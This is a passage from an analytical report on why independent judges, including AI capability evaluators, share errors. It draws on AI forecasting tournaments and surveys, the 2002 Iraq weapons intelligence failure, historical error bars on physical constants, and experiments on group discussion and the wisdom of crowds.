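The tournament's averages could hide a run like that. If a forecaster is too hopeful about peace talks and too gloomy about elections, the two errors may largely cancel in a calibration curve across 344 mixed questions, making the forecaster look well calibrated. An AI evaluator works on a single subject, so it has no errors on other subjects to offset its bias.

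### Four surprises about AI

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people, either superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

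By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

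| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were about as independent as a judge of AI can be. They had excellent records on other subjects, a reason to be accurate, and no evident stake in how capable the models were. They still underestimated the models on all four measures. Pressure from AI companies cannot explain that error, and it did not average out across dozens of people. The experts also tended to underestimate the models, but by less.

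Each percentage can be read as the chance the group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. A well-calibrated forecaster should underestimate progress about as often as they overestimate it, so over many questions these percentages should average about 50% and be 20.1% or lower only about a fifth of the time. All four of the superforecasters' percentages were that low. If the four outcomes were unrelated, this would happen to a calibrated group about once in 600 tries (0.201⁴).

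But the outcomes were closely related. The same advances in language models raised scores on all the tests, so a group that missed those advances would be wrong on all of them. If the four results moved together completely, the chance of such a run could be as high as one in five. For the experts, whose highest figure was 43.5%, the same reasoning gives a chance of anywhere from one in 28 to nearly one in two. The superforecasters' results are therefore a warning sign, while the experts' are compatible with ordinary bad luck. The 38 resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress that are not in the average of four.

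On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

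So these forecasters were not cautious about technology in general. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Different experts covered each field, and perhaps people tend to be hopeful about the field they choose. If so, the AI experts' better result is weaker evidence of insight than it seems. Across all the questions they answered in their own fields, experts were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters.

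### Simple rules and distant risks

The tournament's participants were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they could not beat two mechanical rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

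The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median also could not remove errors that most participants shared. An evaluator that gathers a panel of experts should therefore compare the panel's forecast with an extrapolation of past results and ask the panel to explain any difference.

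One hope for the tournament was that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run danger to trust. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported that participants disagreed widely about threats to humanity and hardly converged after months of argument. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, one group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another put it at 0.12%.

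Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. This may be because 38 questions are too few to rank people reliably, or because predicting a test score three years ahead and judging the chance of catastrophe by 2100 require different abilities. Either way, an excellent record on benchmark forecasts is little reason to trust an evaluator's estimates of catastrophic risk.

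The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### The 2025 survey

The 2022 forecasters made their predictions shortly before ChatGPT appeared, which arguably excuses their surprise, but later forecasters had already seen it. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they were not a neutral sample. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

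Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
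| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents did well on the five benchmarks. They were almost exactly right on two, too low on two and too high on one. Timing helped some of them, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the FrontierMath record to 24% when they answered. They were wrong about Cybench, and Epoch AI's reading of their explanations suggests that many had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

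The respondents were worse at predicting effects in the world. Revenue was almost twice what they expected. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the gap, because many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple and it grew nearly fivefold.

Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" within the year. OpenAI raised it. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give real help to people with only basic training. This miss is the closest to an AI evaluator's work because it concerns danger rather than test scores. But OpenAI assigns its own ratings, so respondents had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities.

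Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that some well-known forecasters did worst on questions where they had predicted too much progress. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. People who think about AI all the time can evidently also err together by predicting too much progress.

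### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, and this panel is larger and better balanced than AI Digest's audience. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

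In that survey, which closed in September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). These are seven famous mathematics problems that carry million-dollar prizes. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

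A question with a distant deadline can hide a large error about speed. A 60% forecast for an event that happens earns a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But if the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would imply only about 6% in the first year, and the experts probably thought later years were more likely than earlier ones. A forecaster who wants to be tested on speed should therefore give probabilities for several dates.

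Todd also reviewed other forecasts by the panel. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 32% by the end of 2026, more than most panellists did. They reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about the same benchmark, though they answered more than six months before the panel. The panel's superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

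Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and a set chosen to make a point will look more one-sided than the whole. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. He attributes his own misses partly to doubt, in early 2025, about whether a recent acceleration would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Hedging was sensible given the uncertainty, but if many people hedge between the same two trends, they will all be wrong in the same direction if either trend holds.

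The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons went out of date fastest. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey run from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panellists predicted the longest task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, a stricter threshold than the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

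On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast for December and came within 25 minutes of the other two. A single new model had more than doubled the record within three weeks of the survey's opening, whereas going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours by the end of December would have meant doubling about every seven months. Evaluators' staff also forecast too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR employee called month-old forecasts of software skills "much too conservative".

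These comparisons assume that METR's measurements are accurate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If METR's tests overstate how fast models are improving, part of the panel's apparent error is actually METR's. However, the revenue figures and mathematical results, which do not depend on METR, also suggest that the panel underestimated progress.

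The forecasters have begun to raise their expectations for AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, panellists twice rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that runs up to technologies as momentous as the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 of a level and experts by 0.20. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts did. In 2026, the median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. A correction based on the 2022 results would have raised superforecasters' AI forecasts more than experts', even though the difference between the two groups had reversed by 2026.

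## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and the inquiries into it

The tournament results show that skilled outsiders can all err in the same direction, but the inquiries into the 2002 Iraq weapons estimate show in far more detail how such an error forms. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told their government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. More than half a dozen agencies took part in the assessment, and most major foreign services also believed that Iraq had such weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found only chemical munitions left over from before 1991.

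### What the agencies judged and what searchers found

*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) was a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint judgment that U.S. intelligence agencies issue. It gave levels of confidence for its main judgments but few probabilities. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, known as the WMD Commission, then compared the group's findings with the estimate and published the results in its *Case Study* (2005).

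| Judgment in October 2002 | Stated confidence | Finding after the war |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has biological weapons | High | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992 |
| Iraq has chemical weapons | High | Iraq destroyed its hidden stocks in 1991 and did not resume production |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's range limit | High | Correct |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to do so since 1991 |

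The agencies also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes, a belief that no unsuccessful search could have disproved.

The judgments in the table were not separate tests, because one mistaken belief could produce several wrong judgments. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and other chemical weapons specialists had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little of a chemical programme. Then reports arrived that Iraq was hiding biological weapons, and the specialists reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. If "high confidence" meant 90%, each of the two false judgments at that level would earn a Brier score of 0.81, but the whole estimate counts for little more than a single forecast.

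Investigators also chose to examine this estimate because it was wrong. Governments rarely appoint a commission to examine an estimate that turned out right, however weak its reasoning. The case therefore cannot show how often American estimates are wrong, or whether they usually exaggerate threats. But the commission had access to the agencies' documents and interviewed hundreds of officials, so it could reconstruct how this error occurred.

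### How a suspicion became a near certainty

Before the agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002, they had underestimated them. In November 1990, they thought that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a programme much larger than any intelligence service had suspected. In 1995, the head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected, and Iraq then admitted making far more biological weapons than the agencies had believed. Analysts naturally concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things and that they had underestimated it. By 2002, they worried about another surprise like the one in 1991.

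Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons before, so they adjusted their estimates upward. But Iraq had since destroyed its stocks, so the adjustment made their estimates worse. An evaluator that has repeatedly underestimated AI models could overestimate them in the same way if progress slowed.

For most of the 1990s, the agencies distinguished between what they suspected and what they had evidence for. As late as December 2000, they reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their view began to shift in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed.

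According to the WMD Commission, a little research would have suggested that the tubes were for rockets. They had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's conventional weapons specialists nevertheless judged them poorly suited to rockets, without knowing the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. Their opinion made the CIA's analysts more confident, although it added no real information. When a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

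Analysts then used Iraq's reputation for deception to dismiss evidence against their theory. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a "cover story". A CIA memorandum treated years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that Iraq's mobile germ laboratories were "well hidden". The commission concluded that analysts had reversed the burden of proof by demanding evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

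How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to fail if the weapons existed. Suppose an analyst starts with an 80% belief that they exist (odds of 4 to 1). If each search would miss real weapons half the time, five independent failures divide the odds by 32 and reduce the belief to 11%. If Iraq hides weapons so well that each search would miss them 95% of the time, the same five failures reduce the belief only to 76%. Both results follow the rules of probability and differ only because of the assumption about Iraq's skill at hiding. But a failed search can never make the weapons more likely, because a search is certain to fail if there is nothing to find. Analysts who treated contrary evidence as further proof of deception went beyond what even an assumption of skilled hiding could justify.

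### One source, many reports

The judgment on biological weapons depended mostly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball". He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile facilities, and that service would not let the Americans question him. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without checking whether he was reliable, because it considered that the analysts' job. The analysts found his technical details plausible and believed his story, which he had made up.

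The estimate attributed its judgment about mobile facilities to multiple sources. The three sources other than Curveball had supplied one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002, but the agency failed to withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the vehicles took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to mislead anyone studying the images.

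Readers of CIA reports often could not tell whether a series of reports came from several people or from the same person repeatedly. Even insiders misjudged how much depended on Curveball. Over lunch in the autumn of 2002, the foreign service's representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

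The same confusion also arose between countries. Intelligence services share reports with their allies but often conceal their sources, so two services that rely on the same person can each take the other's report as confirmation. The WMD Commission thought that extensive sharing of this kind, including of finished analysis, was one reason Western services appeared so unanimous.

The chemical judgment had a different weakness, which the commission calls "layering", or building one judgment on another without carrying the doubt forward. Satellite images showed tanker trucks of a type that had carried Iraqi chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying such weapons again, that the number of trucks meant Iraq's forces already had them, and that Iraq must therefore have resumed production. If each step had an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, all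 three would have had only a 51% chance of being right. The agencies raised their estimate of Iraq's stockpile from between 10 and 100 tonnes to between 100 and 500, while admitting that they had little specific information about it.

Even the apparent increase in truck traffic may have been partly due to increased satellite coverage. American satellites began photographing many more suspected sites in March 2002, the same month analysts started to notice more trucks. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed. Similarly, an AI evaluator that doubles its testing and finds twice as many dangerous behaviours needs to rule out the extra testing as the explanation.

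### The agencies that disagreed

The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the nuclear judgment. It thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear capabilities, but found the evidence inadequate to show that Iraq was rebuilding a full weapons programme. It declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb, and called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The most important of those reports came from documents that the International Atomic Energy Agency recognised as forgeries as soon as it examined them.

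The Energy Department, which had the government's main experts on nuclear technology, concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The tubes were so inefficient for enrichment that Iraq would have needed more than 10,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, and no country secretly pursuing a bomb had operated that many.

The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of other purchases and the African uranium reports. The CIA said it would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. A reader who trusted the Energy Department about the tubes and the CIA about everything else would not have reached the conclusion. The estimate counted both agencies among the "most agencies" that supported the judgment, so their incompatible arguments looked like agreement.

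The Air Force also dissented, correctly judging that Iraq's new drones were mainly for reconnaissance. But none of the dissents in the estimate's key judgments questioned whether Iraq had chemical or biological weapons. The dissenting agencies did well on technical questions they had studied themselves, but they shared the majority's assumption that Iraq had such weapons.

### Groupthink or a reasonable inference

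The Senate Intelligence Committee published the first major American inquiry in July 2004. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found the estimate's judgments either overstated the intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed "groupthink", which, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, had left analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its programmes. The committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, called the assessments "unreasonable" in AP's *Senate report*.

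The WMD Commission was less critical of the original suspicion, which it considered reasonable given Iraq's record. It blamed the agencies for letting the suspicion harden and for not telling officials how weak the evidence was. In Britain, an inquiry led by the former cabinet secretary Lord Butler similarly concluded in 2004 that the government's public dossier had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified.

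The political scientist Robert Jervis doubted that "groupthink" described what had happened. The psychologist Irving Janis had used the word for small, close-knit groups whose members suppress their doubts to preserve harmony. Many agencies worked on Iraq, and some of them quarrelled openly. A former senior official told the commission that the CIA's tests of the tubes were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". People who never meet can reach the same wrong answer if they start from the same assumption and read the same reports, so encouraging people to speak up in meetings would not have been enough.

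Jervis also thought better methods would probably not have changed the conclusion. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of his book *Why Intelligence Fails*, quotes him calling the agencies' reading of Saddam Hussein "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". He thought the real failure was presenting it with such certainty.

An analyst who gave a 75% chance that Iraq had the weapons would have favored the wrong conclusion but could still have been perfectly calibrated, since one in four such judgments should turn out false. The agencies' error is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than their confidence despite weaknesses they could have found at the time.

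Jervis's defence is strongest for the chemical and biological judgments in October 2002. It is weaker for the tubes, where the relevant facts were available, and weaker still for judgments made closer to the invasion. UN inspectors worked inside Iraq for four months before the war, and SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* argues that Western governments ignored much of what the inspectors learned. Someone who reasonably believed in October that Iraq had the weapons should have been less sure by March.

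### Whether political pressure played a part

The WMD Commission found no evidence that analysts had changed a judgment because of political pressure, and all the analysts it interviewed denied having done so. The Washington Examiner's *(Update) “Politicized” Intelligence and the CIA* (2006) quotes Roberts as saying that his committee had interviewed more than 250 analysts for the Senate inquiry and that none had reported pressure at the time.

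Paul Pillar, one of those interviewed, later described a subtler kind of influence. He was the national intelligence officer for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006), was in charge of coordinating assessments on Iraq. He wrote in Foreign Affairs that analysts knew which conclusions the administration would welcome. According to War Is Crime's *Ex-CIA Official Faults Use of Data on Iraq*, he compared this to a strong wind blowing steadily in one direction and thought people might bend with it unconsciously.

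Pillar's critics replied that the failing he described was inside the agencies. He had said that reports suiting the administration were approved more easily, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* argued that this meant the intelligence community had politicised itself. But both explanations can be true, because managers can anticipate what officials want without receiving an order.

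The commission's interviews partly support Pillar. An Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The holder of Pillar's post told the commission about a "zeitgeist" surrounding the work, but said he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion with the intelligence they had. Interviews are a good way to find out whether anyone gave improper orders but a poor way to detect unconscious bias, because a biased analyst can sincerely deny it.

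But the error began too early for pressure over the coming war to explain it. The fear of being fooled again dated from 1991, and Curveball's reports had begun to change the biological assessment in 2000, before the Bush administration took office. Political pressure better explains why so few people went back to check. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre told the WMD Commission that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus. After the war, two of them pressed the centre to correct its assessments and had to leave.

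An AI evaluator could face similar pressure even if no company can veto its reports, because it may still guess what the company would prefer to hear. METR's admission about its judgment calls is a mild example.

### Why Canada's analysts reached a different view

Alan Barnes, whose unit produced the scored Canadian forecasts, was also closely involved in Canada's assessments of Iraq, which he describes in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*. Canada shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, so its analysts had largely the same information as the Americans. In August 2002, they concluded that any chemical weapons left over from before 1991 could exist only in very small quantities and were probably unusable. They saw no convincing sign that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons or was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They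 were less sure about biological weapons, which are easier to hide.

The Canadians also believed that Saddam wanted such weapons in the long run. But they thought he might have suspended his programmes, so they could treat a lack of evidence as a sign that there was nothing to find. They reasoned that a serious nuclear programme would need far more equipment than the scattered items the Americans had identified, and that even elaborate deception could not completely hide it. In terms of the earlier calculation, they thought a search was much less likely to miss a real programme.

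Barnes considers the lack of political pressure the most notable difference between the two countries, ahead of their differing assumptions. He has an obvious interest in the verdict. According to a 2020 Canadian Press report on the CKOM website, he was the lead drafter of 21 of the assessments and supervised 20 others, and much of the material is still secret. Politics in Ottawa may also have favoured the right answer. *But he has nothing on at all!* (Sayle, 2010) argues that professional advice only reinforced the prime minister's initial opposition to the war.

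Barnes's own evidence also complicates his explanation. Some Canadian officials pushed his unit to move closer to the American view because they feared damaging relations with Washington, but it refused. Canada's domestic security service, which served the same government, tended to support the American claims. The Strategist's *Iraq lessons learned* reports a similar split in Australia, where the defence intelligence agency stayed sceptical while the assessment office in the prime minister's department took a harder line as war approached. Since agencies serving the same government disagreed, national politics cannot be the whole explanation.

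Canada's dissent did little to change the apparent consensus abroad. According to CKOM, officials marked the unit's Iraq assessments "Canadian Eyes Only" to avoid an uncomfortable disagreement with the Americans. The security service had written in a report that Saddam seemed eager to acquire nuclear weapons quickly. It withdrew the report after Barnes's unit objected, but Washington had already received a copy and took it as a sign that Canada agreed.

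## How separate groups come to share an error

The Iraq estimate went wrong partly because agencies that looked separate relied on the same assumption and the same informant. Similar errors can arise whenever several judges assess the same question. A short formula gives the value of their agreement, and experiments on groups help explain where shared errors come from.

### What five judges are worth

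Suppose we average n judges' estimates of the same quantity. Each judge's error has variance σ², which is its average squared size after removing any constant bias. The errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one judge's error gives no information about another's, and if ρ is 1, they all make the same error.

To find the variance of the average, add up every judge's variance and the covariance of every pair, then divide by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so:

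Variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, averaging five judges cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If each pair of judges has an error correlation ρ of 0.6, the variance falls only to 68%, which is equivalent to averaging about 1.47 independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps. At the same correlation, a hundred judges are equivalent to only 1.66 independent ones, and the limit for any number of judges is 1/ρ, or about 1.67.

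Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. If each judge has the same bias b, the expected squared error of their average is b² plus the variance above. Suppose evaluators tend to underestimate a model's time horizon by three hours, with separate random errors of about two hours each. One evaluator's expected squared error is 9 + 4 = 13, and the average of five evaluators has an expected squared error of 9 + 4/5 = 9.8. The typical error falls from 3.6 hours to 3.1, and adding more evaluators could not bring it below three.

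Correlated errors can be positive for one model and negative for the next, so they may cancel out over a long record, whereas a constant bias never does. With only a few known outcomes, nobody can tell the two apart.

Readers usually assess an average's reliability by how much the judges disagree, but disagreement reflects only the errors the judges don't share. With ρ at 0.6, the expected variance among five judges' answers is 0.4σ². A reader who assumed the judges were independent would divide that by five and estimate the variance of the average as 0.08σ², when it is actually 0.68σ². The reader's margin of error would be about three times too narrow. A bias common to all the judges would make the reader underestimate the error even more, since it produces no disagreement.

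### Error bars on physical constants

Physics is a good place to look for shared errors because later measurements are often precise enough to check earlier ones against. In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge combined the best available measurements of the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres a second, plus or minus 4. The accepted value is now 299,792.458, so Birge's figure was too low by about four times its stated margin, although several laboratories had obtained results close to it.

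This was part of a pattern. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, first published in 1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light. Physicists had consistently reported uncertainties that were too small for their actual errors. The paper compared this with the overconfidence psychologists find when they ask people to give ranges for uncertain quantities.

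The physicists had been careful. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, pointed out that a laboratory often bases its error estimate on repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating an experiment shows how much the readings scatter. But if the laboratory's clock runs slow, every reading is off by the same proportion, and a thousand more readings will shrink the error bar without correcting this error. Experimenters have to use their judgment to allow for such faults, and it is hard to allow enough for a fault that nobody has thought of.

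That explains why a single laboratory's error bars are too narrow, but not why several laboratories would err in the same direction. Unrelated faults would tend to cancel in the average. The laboratories may have used similar equipment or corrections, or influenced one another. A physicist whose measurement of the speed of light disagrees with the accepted value is likely to search for mistakes, while one whose measurement agrees is likely to stop searching and publish. Physicists therefore correct mistakes that push results away from the accepted value more often than mistakes that push results towards it. This can happen without cheating or a financial interest in the result.

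Particle physicists count a result as a discovery only if it lies at least five standard deviations from what existing theory predicts. They adopted this rule after many announced findings failed to hold up. If the stated errors were exactly right, chance alone would produce such a result about once in 3.5 million tries. The threshold is this strict partly because physicists' stated errors are often wrong.

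### What group members leave unsaid

In theory, separate judges should be able to correct one another by talking, because each may know something the others do not. Psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in *Pooling of unshared information in group decision making* (1985), with discouraging results.

In one experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones. When every member read all the information, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In another version, each member read all four bad points but only two of the good ones, and each got a different two. Each group still had all the information between them, but only 24% chose the best candidate. Members mostly discussed the information they already shared and the information that supported the candidate they already preferred.

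Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. Groups whose members each held part of the information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members each had all of it. The groups with divided information also mentioned far more of the shared information than of the unshared.

More discussion would solve only part of the problem. Later experiments suggest that almost half of such groups would choose wrongly even if their members exchanged every relevant fact, because people give less weight to new information that contradicts their initial preference. Members would do better to hear all the evidence before forming a preference.

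These experiments are somewhat unfair to groups, since the researchers arranged the facts so that every member started with a misleading impression. Nobody knows how often that happens outside the laboratory, but it is most likely where some facts are confidential. For example, METR cannot tell other evaluators about the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so they could discuss only what the company had allowed all of them to know.

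### Whether talking makes estimates worse

Even exchanging bare numbers can create a false impression of certainty. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy and the number of murders in the country in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money only for being close to the truth, not for conforming.

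The students' first answers shared a bias even before anyone had seen anyone else's. The median was too low on all six questions, by between 1% and 61%. The average was too high on all six, because a few students guessed enormous numbers. For the population density of Switzerland, which is 184 people per square kilometre, the median was 130 and the average was 2,644. Even with independent judges, whether the group's answer was too high or too low depended on the method used to combine their answers.

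When students could see other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become significantly more accurate. The true value ended up further from the middle of the group's estimates and nearer the edge. The students nevertheless became more confident.

Critics replied that the same results contain good news for the individuals. For any set of estimates, the following is always true:

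Error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

The group's error and individuals' errors are both squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. If diversity falls while the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Later analyses of the Zurich data confirmed that this happened.

Suppose five evaluators estimate a time horizon at 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12 hours, and the true figure is 10. Their average is 9, so the group's squared error is 1. The average individual squared error is 5, and the diversity is 4. Then they talk, and all five settle on 9 hours. Each evaluator's squared error is now 1, down from an average of 5, and the group's average has not changed. But the original estimates ranged from 6 to 12, which included the true figure, and now there is no range. The discussion helps someone who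 reads only one of the five reports, but it leaves someone who reads all five and counts them as separate confirmations worse off.

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found conditions in which the group's average also improves. They recruited 1,360 people online, placed most of them in networks of 40, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. Participants answered three times. Before the second and third answers, those in networks saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, while a control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

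In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of estimates fell, as it had in Zurich, this time by 43%. But average individual error also fell by 23%, and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. The group's average did not improve significantly in the control group, so a second chance to think cannot explain the gain. The gain seems to have arisen because people whose first answers were accurate changed them less than people whose first answers were poor, and so drew the others towards the truth. Becker and his co-authors argue that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect this improvement.

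In the other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else, and the group drifted towards that person's first estimate. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when that estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. A field whose members all watch one respected organisation resembles these networks. The field's accuracy depends heavily on whether that organisation is right, though an organisation that earned its respect through accuracy would be a better guide than a randomly chosen person.

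The benefit to individuals is largely consistent across experiments. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed six datasets with 2,236 trials, each with one group answering one question. Estimates grew more alike in 90% of the trials. People who revised their answers usually improved, often even when their group's average got worse. But in networks with one dominant member, when the group got worse, its members were no more likely to improve than chance would predict.

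The effect on the group's average is much less reliable. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the best network depends on the first answers. If a few people guess wildly, as they did about Switzerland's population density, giving everyone equal influence lets those guesses distort the average. A dominant member can then help, because a randomly chosen member is unlikely to have guessed wildly. If the first answers are spread more evenly, equal influence works better. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát similarly conclude that open discussion can help or harm depending on the first answers. They expect exchanging numbers alone to help more consistently.

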